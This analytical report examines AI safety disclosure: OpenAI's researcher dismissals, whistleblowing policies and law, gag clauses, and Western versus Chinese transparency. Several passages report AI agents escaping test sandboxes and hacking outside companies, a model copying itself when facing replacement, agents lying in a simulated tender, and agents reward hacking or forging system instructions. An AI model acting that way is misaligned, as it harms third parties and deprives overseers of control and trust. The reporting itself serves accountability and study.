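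Nobody has publicly established who gave The Information its story. Greenblatt denies that he did, and OpenAI has not published evidence against any of the three or said what information they mishandled. There is also no proof that their views on safety led to the dismissals. The deleted messages might have shown a leak or cleared everyone. Wang's case is especially unclear, because OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the email access itself. Either the reason Wang remembers is wrong, or OpenAI objected to something else that it has not described.

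Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have found real breaches of procedure and punished them more harshly because the people involved had been a nuisance. Balesni himself suggested a badly run investigation combined with "paranoia and lack of sleep", a more mundane explanation that part of him would prefer.

Other employees can draw a lesson without knowing the true reason. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties, which could also hamper outside checks on the company. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has surveyed the staff. But an inquiry that extended to personal phones very likely had some effect.

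OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" in early 2024, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. That April it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the superalignment team, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining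 employees know this.

### Which developers publish their whistleblowing policies?

A whistleblowing policy sets out whom staff can approach with a concern and what the company promises not to do to them. AIWI rates six developers on how open they are about their policies. In June 2026 all six acknowledged having one, but only OpenAI had published its policy, and none reported outcomes such as the number of complaints or what happened to the people who made them. Anthropic had released a narrower policy for reports that it had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its main safety commitments.

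AIWI does not assess the quality of policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) tried to, scoring them from 0 to 10. The table combines the two sets of results. A dash means the organisation did not rate that company.

| Developer | Policy public, June 2026 | Policy quality, Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | no | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | yes | 4.8 |
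| Anthropic | no | 4.7 |
| Meta | no | 2.2 |
| xAI | no | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | — | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | — | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | — | 0.0 |
| Mistral | no | — |

The top three scored almost the same, but for different reasons. OpenAI got 10 for making its policy easy to find and only 3 for the range of people it covered. Google and Anthropic got 10 for the range of people, but 2 and 0 respectively for how easy their policies were to find. The institute could mark unpublished policies partly because it had asked the companies about them, so some marks depend on what companies said about themselves. Anthropic, for example, described its protections in a survey answer, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). A low mark may also reflect a company choosing not to answer. Z.ai preferred not to say whether it had a policy, according to Future of Life Institute's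 *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has the institute's latest results, which cover governance as a whole. The best of nine companies got a B for governance and accountability, and four got an F.

OpenAI's marks also predate its new policy of January 2026, which is 13 pages long, up from three. The new policy makes "AI safety concerns" a separate category, which includes gaps in the company's attempts to break its own models. Staff who make a report should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30. If the case involves retaliation, discrimination or harassment, the company will check on them again 30 to 45 days after closing it. A compliance team now coordinates reports, which used to go through the legal department, whose first duty is to protect the company. AIWI, which had sent OpenAI its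 criticisms of the old policy, judged that the new one wholly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations.

The policy still lacks the provisions that would matter most to a frightened employee. Its promise of no retaliation isn't legally binding beyond what statutes already require, it describes no way to appeal, and it doesn't commit the company to publishing figures on how it handles reports. The October dismissals took place under the policy that AIWI judged in January to be the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer.

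OpenAI first published a policy in October 2024, five months after the press exposed its exit contracts. It leads AIWI's ratings at least partly because the public had already caught it silencing people, so a high rating for openness is poor evidence of an open culture. A good internal channel doesn't necessarily lead to more exposure either. A 2020 George Washington University study cited by AIWI analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, and found that companies with more reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits. Perhaps staff who can get a problem fixed internally have less to tell a reporter. If so, a developer with a working system would have fewer publicly known shortfalls, both because it had fewer shortfalls and because a smaller share of them became public.

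### What the law protects

The US has no single law protecting whistleblowers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers to the public as well as crimes, but only for government employees. In the private sector, protection usually depends on reporting a particular kind of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports that someone broke the law. New York is an exception, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Protection can also depend on where an employee reports. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial whistleblower law, does not protect employees from retaliation if they complain only inside the company and not to the SEC.

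California's SB 53 was written for AI developers, but it protects only "covered employees", the few whose work involves dealing with critical safety risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. A danger counts only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law separately protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53, which is probably more useful, because the largest developers must now follow the safety frameworks they publish. Breaking a promise made in a framework can therefore violate the law, but breaking one made in a blog post, as OpenAI's pledge of computing power was, does not.

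SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give whistleblowers monthly updates and brief their directors every quarter. OpenAI's policy does not explicitly commit to the monthly updates or quarterly briefings, although the company may provide them anyway. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company. It does not protect those who go to a newspaper, yet newspapers made public eight of the nine insider cases in the table.

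The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of the gap. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law, though it offers no rewards. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had realised in June 2026 that agents could escape from a test and reach Hugging Face's servers, and had told a government agency. Sayidali and colleagues, who give a similar example, think it unclear whether existing law would have protected the engineer. The bill would do so if the engineer reasonably believed the danger existed. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill would cover former employees and contractors, as well as reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology.

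Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate sent it to its health and labour committee. Later, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The act was still pending on 5 November.

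Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, when any bill that has not passed lapses and its sponsors must start again. Bernie Sanders will probably chair the committee that has held the bill, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. States have not moved quickly to act in Congress's place. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

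The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. Like most American state law, it protects only reports of lawbreaking. But the AI Act places safety duties on the makers of the most capable models, so more safety shortfalls count as breaches in the EU. The directive probably helps few of the insiders who know most, because most employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI work in the United States.

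Even the federal bill might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers. Their alleged offence was talking to a nonprofit rather than to an agency or Congress, and OpenAI would have argued that it dismissed them for another reason.

### Who ends up talking

These pressures affect current and former employees differently. People who have left a company no longer have a job there to lose, which is why an exit contract that threatens their shares is an effective way to silence them. The insiders' open letter of June 2024 fits this pattern. Six of the seven named signatories had left the company they were warning about, and the seventh worked at Google DeepMind. Four of the six anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI.

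Current staff do talk, but usually anonymously. Most of the cases that AIWI published came from anonymous sources. Some of Kahn's informants on the missing computing power feared for their jobs, so they presumably still had them. Former staff supply most of the testimony that outsiders can attribute to someone, but that doesn't show that they supply most of the information. The clearest exception is the Microsoft employee who went public with his warning about the company's image generator while he still worked there.

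Safety researchers have more reason to speak than security or infrastructure staff. They see both the tests and the promises, and many took the job because they worry about the technology. They also know people at organisations such as METR and Redwood, some of whom could offer them work. Security staff have stricter duties of secrecy, and at OpenAI they inspected the phones. Describing a weakness may also help an attacker.

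The known cases weakly support this. Of the nine insider cases in the table, four concern how a company ran its safety work, and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped reveal a fifth, the exit contracts. Only one, the intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages, concerns security. But several of these stories have anonymous sources, who could include a security engineer.

Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers, and 12 said they had come across sexually explicit material, including requests for AI-generated child abuse material. Such requests were clearly harmful, so the usual reasons for silence were weaker than in a dispute over how long a test should take.

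The people dismissed in October were safety researchers in regular contact with outsiders, the kind of insider most likely to speak. The dismissals may have frightened other insiders, but they did not silence everyone. The following month, unnamed sources were still telling reporters about the fears of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

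## Is OpenAI worse than other Western developers, or easier to see into?

OpenAI accounts for eleven of the twenty failures in the table, and Google for one. Either OpenAI has had more safety shortfalls than its rivals, or outsiders learn about a larger share of its shortfalls, or both.

If OpenAI behaves worse than its rivals, it should do badly on measures that don't rely on leaks. When several companies share a practice, OpenAI's version should usually be harsher, and OpenAI should still have the most known failures after reporters have scrutinized its rivals. If OpenAI is mainly easier to see into, it should do about as well as its rivals on measures applied equally to all of them. The same practices should also come to light at rivals, but later, and the rivals' counts of known failures should rise as reporters scrutinize them.

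### Why so much is known about OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors gave almost no details at the time, but Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats and then had less reason to stay silent. In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

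The crisis is evidence for both explanations. If Toner is right that the chief executive misled his directors about safety, that is a serious failing. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to worries about product safety or security, though OpenAI published only a summary of the review. But the public heard of the quarrel because OpenAI's directors had both the power and the motive to remove the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google DeepMind is one division of a much larger company, so a similar quarrel at either company would probably end in a quiet departure.

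Safety staff then began to leave, including Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever in May 2024. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI still had about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of highly capable AI. The departures suggest unhappiness inside the company, but they also increase the number of former staff who might talk.

Google has had a similar run, although later and over a different issue. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that around 600 employees signed a petition against classified military work in April 2026. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in June and wrote the next month that senior managers had insisted the company would not sign. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* he describes drafting a 25-page proposal that included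 contract language, and asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to use his influence to stop the deal. If Turner's account is right, Google broke an assurance to its staff, much as OpenAI broke its computing pledge. But Google gave its assurance privately, so reporters had no published commitment to check the company's actions against.

Lawsuits have made more information about OpenAI public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded xAI, sued it in 2024, and his case forced insiders to testify. In a deposition that became public in late 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The court papers revealed no shortfall that belongs in the table, but they added sworn testimony to accounts that had mostly rested on anonymous sources. More disclosures may follow. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face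 in July 2026, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

OpenAI has also made promises that outsiders can check. To win approval for its restructuring in October 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general. One term gave the nonprofit a year to add a director who does not also sit on the commercial company's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review marking the agreement's first anniversary, accepts that this met the requirement but objects that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. Google never went through such a conversion, so outsiders have no comparable agreement to check it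 against.

Press attention is harder to weigh. Newspapers write more about a company that fails more, but they also give the first company caught more coverage than those caught later. When Google confirmed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* introduced the news as something that would probably sound familiar.

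### How outsiders rate the developers

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of developers by a single standard. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts used published material and a voluntary company survey to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The table shows the scores of the six Western companies, out of a maximum of 4.3, alongside the failures counted earlier.

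| Developer | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, Dec 2025 | Failures among the twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | 2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | — | 0 |

OpenAI came second, and Mistral, which came last, has no known failures. The grades support the view that OpenAI is somewhat worse than Anthropic, but not that it is worse than the rest. Its lead over Google DeepMind is small. The final scores are averages of seven experts' marks, and the two companies would have tied if two experts had graded OpenAI one full letter lower.

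The index might help answer this question, but its grades also depend partly on how visible a company is. Its evidence includes news articles, so leaks about OpenAI probably lower OpenAI's grade. But openness raises a company's grade, because information sharing is one of the six areas, and OpenAI got a B- for it. Averaging the letter grades for the other five areas leaves the six companies in the same order, with Anthropic at 2.4, OpenAI at about 2.0 and Google DeepMind at 1.8. Not answering the index's survey also lowers a company's grade. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and all four finished in the bottom half. Mistral replied that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models.

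The reviewers' advice shows that how much outsiders can see of a company can distort even a careful rating. They told OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risks of new models. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement, so its arrangement may be better or worse than OpenAI's.

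Changes to safety pledges were equally visible at all the leading companies, because anyone could compare the old and new versions of the documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each published pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers, and all four have since weakened or dropped them, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported.

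The index doesn't cover the summer's agent incidents because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Those incidents are the best evidence against OpenAI that doesn't depend on insiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and RubyGems, and according to the table, outside victims exposed both break-ins. The table lists no such case for any rival. Victims have no particular reason to notice one developer's agents sooner than another's. But two cases are very few. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were equally likely to be responsible for each break-in, the same company would still be responsible for both one time in four. The UK government also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alike, and models from both companies broke into outside software.

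### The same clause at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism by former staff became public in May 2024. A similar ban on some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain became public 29 months later.

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer who had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month over the same issue, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He pointed out that it made no exception for reports that British whistleblowing law protects. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Kirsch had complained about the clause in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing changed.

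| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ban appeared | exit papers | employment terms, including a confidentiality agreement |
| Length | life | life |
| Pressure to comply | loss of vested shares; signers could not mention the agreement | no reported financial penalty |
| Earliest known date | 2019 (share provision) | 2024 |
| Became public | 17 May 2024 | 21 October 2026 |
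| Route | former staff and leaked documents, via Vox | two named leavers, via the BBC and X |
| Response | dropped the clause and released most former staff | promised not to enforce it against leavers; new contracts no longer extend it past departure; existing contracts unchanged |

OpenAI's terms were harsher. A Google researcher who broke the ban risked a lawsuit that Google would have struggled to win, because section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act voids any contract term to the extent that it bars a protected disclosure. A departing OpenAI employee could lose shares worth more than a house. This comparison gives some support to the view that OpenAI behaved worse. But once the clauses were public, OpenAI did more than Google to undo them. Google's promise of 30 October was a message to staff from an executive, and employees told the Washington Post that they wanted the clause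 removed from existing contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

OpenAI's terms may also have come out first because they were harsh. OpenAI presented its clause to departing employees along with a threat to their savings, so they could hardly miss it. Some Google staff learned they had signed the ban only when Liguori's interview prompted them to reread their contracts. Dozens then discussed it internally, and some posted an emoji reading "1984".

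It isn't clear that Google's clause stayed hidden for longer than OpenAI's. OpenAI's share provision was about five years old when Vox reported it, while the earliest known copy of Google's ban on criticism dates from 2024. But from May 2024, reporters covering AI knew to ask about such clauses. In 2025 Business Insider even reported on DeepMind's non-compete rules, which stop some staff from moving to competitors. A critic urged employees not to sign, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, and Google called its contracts standard for the market. The ban on criticism still didn't become public for more than another year.

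Anthropic had a milder version. In July 2024, weeks after the OpenAI story, a user of the forum LessWrong alleged that the company had asked departing staff to agree to such terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, confirmed that some severance agreements had contained them, said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested shares, and promised not to enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. So the practice was fairly common, and OpenAI's version was the most coercive of the three.

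After May 2024, most of OpenAI's former staff knew they could criticise it freely. Some of Google DeepMind's British staff believed until October 2026 that they never could, and Kirsch says the contracts made colleagues afraid to speak about AI safety, according to Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*. Any other failures they knew about were therefore less likely to become public over that period.

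### Four developers and one contractor

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, runs simulated hacking exercises to test how well AI models can attack computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all used it. In 2026 a configuration mistake left its exercises connected to the internet, and models from all four companies broke into real organisations.

| Developer | Breach | Became public | Who spoke first |
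|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | from April | 30 July | the company |
| OpenAI | — | 4 August | the company |
| Meta | — | 5 August | The Information, then the company the same day |
| Google | May | 18 September | the Wall Street Journal, then the company |

The failures were nearly identical. According to Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026), OpenAI's exercise had a fictional target that shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one. Google's model made the same mistake and guessed a password to get in. In two further runs, it found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them. Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in an outside company's service and, according to The Information's sources, altered that company's internal environment.

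The four companies differed more in what they did next. Anthropic searched for breaches after the attack on Hugging Face, found three and made them public. Meta heard about its breach from Irregular and was investigating when The Information reported it. Meta confirmed the story that day and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Nobody outside Meta knows whether it would have disclosed the breach without the article.

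Google's decision is clearer, because Irregular told it about the breaches in late July and it chose not to disclose them publicly. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google justified this by saying the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay researchers to find weaknesses. It had informed the three businesses and federal authorities. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the breaches on a Friday, after the Wall Street Journal had asked questions.

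Google had a fair point about harm, and it did tell the people most affected. Its bug bounty comparison is weaker, because companies that run bounties invite strangers to test them, and these three had not invited Gemini. But OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about the German wiki, which it also kept quiet about until a newspaper found out, so the two companies differ less in their willingness to disclose than appears in the table.

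On 17 September 2026, Irregular knew that Google had suffered the same failure as three of its rivals, but a careful reader of the news would have concluded that Google had avoided it. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* quotes Irregular's spokesperson as saying on 5 August, about the Meta breach, that there were "no current open issues". That may have been true of the fault itself, which Irregular could have fixed by then. But a contractor in that position knows more about its clients' failures than the public does, and depends on those clients for its income.

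The four cases also weren't discovered independently. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, which led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved. That discovery led Anthropic to search its records with Irregular's help, and Irregular's warnings to Google and Meta probably followed from that search. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intruder, all four cases might still be unknown.

This pair supports the view that OpenAI is easier to see into than Google, at least for this kind of failure, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI is also worse. In the Irregular tests, models used access that someone had left open. The agents that reached Hugging Face got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, and no other developer has reported anything comparable.

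### What the matched cases leave out

Matching compares companies that did the same thing, so it can show whose version became public sooner but not whether OpenAI did other things that its rivals never did. For most of OpenAI's eleven rows, nobody outside Google knows whether Google did the same thing. For example, Google may also have cut its safety tests from months to days, or it may not have.

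The matched cases also depend on what has become public. If OpenAI and Google share a practice that has become public only at OpenAI, it counts as an OpenAI failure until someone at Google talks. The Gemini breaches would still be hidden in this way if the Wall Street Journal had not asked about them. Shared practices that have not become public anywhere are missing. With only two sets of matched cases, one unusual employee or one persistent reporter could account for much of the pattern.

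### xAI and Meta

xAI has two rows in the table and finished close to the bottom of the index. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure that links a dangerous test result to a decision about release. They also found no data on whether xAI's models could do AI research, a capability that could speed up the development of still more powerful systems. xAI was one of the companies that didn't answer the survey, so some of these gaps may be failures to report and not failures to act.

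Workers at xAI have spoken to Business Insider, but they described what they had seen on their screens. Only someone who knows that a test for dangerous capabilities should have happened would notice that it was skipped, and a company with two or three safety staff has very few such people. xAI has also promised less than OpenAI, so reporters have fewer commitments to check it against. Both facts would lower the number of known failures at xAI without improving its conduct, so its two rows are a poor guide to how it behaves. Judging by the index, xAI is probably worse than OpenAI.

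Meta's position is less clear. It rose from sixth to fourth in the index after publishing a more detailed safety framework, and it pays outsiders who find ways its models could be misused to cause catastrophic harm. But the reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper and undermined by "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". OpenAI says it never used its clause to take anything back, and Google has said it won't enforce its own against people who leave. Meta went to an arbitrator, who in March 2025 temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a memoir that criticised the company. Her book is mostly about Facebook's politics and management, but the case showed Meta's staff what might happen to them if they spoke publicly about AI safety.

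### After the scrutiny spread

Google's problems also became public in autumn 2026, with the Gemini breaches and the ban on criticism. The November reports of fears about unreleased models involved Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

The matched cases add five entries to the twenty in the table: OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's breaches in the Irregular tests, and the clauses at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI then has twelve of the twenty-five cases, Google and Anthropic have three each, and Meta has two. Through August 2026, OpenAI had six cases and Google had one. From September to November, OpenAI had six more and Google had two more.

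We would expect this narrowing if OpenAI had mainly been easier to see into, though the counts are small enough that it could be luck. OpenAI also kept adding cases three times as fast as Google while reporters were looking at both, which is some evidence that its conduct was worse. But scrutiny of OpenAI rose that autumn too, and one of its six new cases became public because OpenAI decided to start publishing incidents.

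On these counts OpenAI has four times as many known failures as Google. It has more actual failures only if a failure at OpenAI is less than four times as likely to become public as one at Google. For things that only staff can see, a fourfold difference is easy to believe, given what Google's British employees thought would happen if they criticised the company. It is harder to believe for break-ins at other organisations, because the victims are outside both companies. OpenAI may well have been worse than Google at containing its agents in 2026, while the record of its broken promises mostly reflects how many people were able to describe them. Victims don't always notice a break-in, though, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not. If Google and Meta searched their past test runs as widely as Anthropic did and published the results, the comparison would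 no longer depend on who noticed.

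## Why is so little known about Chinese developers?

Google's safety failures became public later than OpenAI's, and very few failures by Chinese developers have become public. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures quoted in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, but only one of the twenty cases in the table is Chinese. It is DeepSeek's publicly accessible database, which a foreign security firm found.

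### What the companies publish about their tests

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted how often nine leading Chinese companies publish safety results. It found results for 31 of 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, or 3.6%, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies had published results by launch for only nine models, or 1.1%. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

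A result counted only if it concerned a named model and something specific, such as harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). A company's general claim that it had trained or evaluated a model for safety did not count. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with statements too vague to qualify.

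The counting method lowers the figure. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest scores one out of eight, even if the largest was the most important one to test. The count also starts in 2021, two years before OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, so it includes models from a time when few developers anywhere published such results. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name versions and sizes differently.

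SemiAnalysis also did not give a comparable US figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety documents for some major launches, but applying the same count to all their smaller releases would very likely give a figure far below 100%.

Safety disclosure looks less rare when counted by company. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety research organisation, examined 13 leading Chinese developers for a report covering May 2024 to June 2025. Nine had published technical reports and three had given concrete safety results, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. Those three make up 23% of the companies, whereas the share by release was 3.6%.

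The two counts had similar results for the gravest dangers. Concordia AI found no published results on chemical or biological weapons or on loss of control. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Counting each size of a model separately can lower the percentage of models with published results, but it can't reduce that percentage to zero.

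The companies may have run such tests in private. They certainly run others, because the state requires them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese developers have to run a battery of tests and submit the results, and that the overwhelming majority of the work concerns political and social content. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the tests contain 20,000 to 70,000 questions, which check whether the model answers properly, refuses what it should and doesn't refuse too much. So a Chinese model may have gone through more compulsory testing than an American one without the public seeing any results or anyone checking whether it could help someone make a weapon.

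In December 2024, 17 companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent signed commitments to set up safety teams and to attack their own models in search of weaknesses. DeepSeek says in a public document that it does safety evaluations and attack tests. Without results for particular models, outsiders can't tell whether any of these companies kept their commitments, and reporters would have no evidence if one didn't.

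### What agents built on Chinese models have done

Reuters examined more than 200 documents, including university papers and technical reports, and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. The Straits Times published the resulting article in autumn 2026 as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Reuters identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents built on Chinese models deceived someone, copied themselves or pushed at the limits set for them. It found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown.

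Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many of them designed to bring out bad behaviour, and not every agent had a Chinese operator. In a March 2026 experiment, researchers at Beihang University, Peking University and other institutions had agents bid for contracts in a simulated tender. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models in the same test produced similar results, so the results reflect current models in general and reveal very little about Chinese companies.

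Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in March 2025 that a system running on an Alibaba model had copied itself into another computing environment without being told to. It did so after coming across information that it was about to be replaced.

Experiments of this sort show what a model will do in situations researchers have built. The best public source on what happened inside the companies is their own technical papers. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a government-funded think tank, reviewed the ones Chinese developers published in 2026. Nearly all the problems these papers report come from reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task as intended. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that this is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

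| Developer | What it has reported | What it has left out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Agents reached the code-hosting site GitHub despite blocked access, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems | — |
| Z.ai and Xiaomi | Agents used network access open to them to look for answers outside the test | — |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 tried to leave its test environment for answers; Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more inclined to | Whether the attempts succeeded |
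| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing | Whether it left its test environment for answers |
| MiniMax | Models gamed their rewards in mathematical proofs and as chatbots | Whether they did so by leaving a test environment |

None of these papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured test environment or caused an incident in somebody else's systems, and no outside evaluator has produced evidence of such an agent. DeepSeek's model did reach GitHub, but through a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it out. OpenAI's agents also started out through a gap, an internal package manager that OpenAI had allowed to reach the internet. They then broke into another company, which no Chinese developer's agent is known to have done.

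DeepSeek gave the most detail, so it has the longest entry in the table. MiniMax and Moonshot may have had the same problems but written less about them.

### Why a failure might stay hidden

Rules from 2025 require Chinese companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. That alone does not distinguish China from the US, where California's SB 53 also keeps incident reports from the public and no comprehensive federal rule guarantees disclosure. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index credited binding incident-reporting requirements with giving Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than Western rivals had, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

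The bigger difference is how free companies are to disclose incidents voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish several of their 2026 incidents. Z.ai similarly once kept a public ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified in software (flaws in code that attackers can exploit), and said it listed only those already public. Chinese rules govern how companies and researchers disclose such flaws. Z.ai later removed the ledger from its website, where it now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

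Colville takes the change as a sign that the government can close such channels at will. In the shorter version of his analysis, Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, he writes only that the government "may" stop companies that want to disclose. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since neither version cites an order to remove the ledger, and Z.ai may have acted on its own out of caution. Either way, information that the company used to release to the public now goes through the state first.

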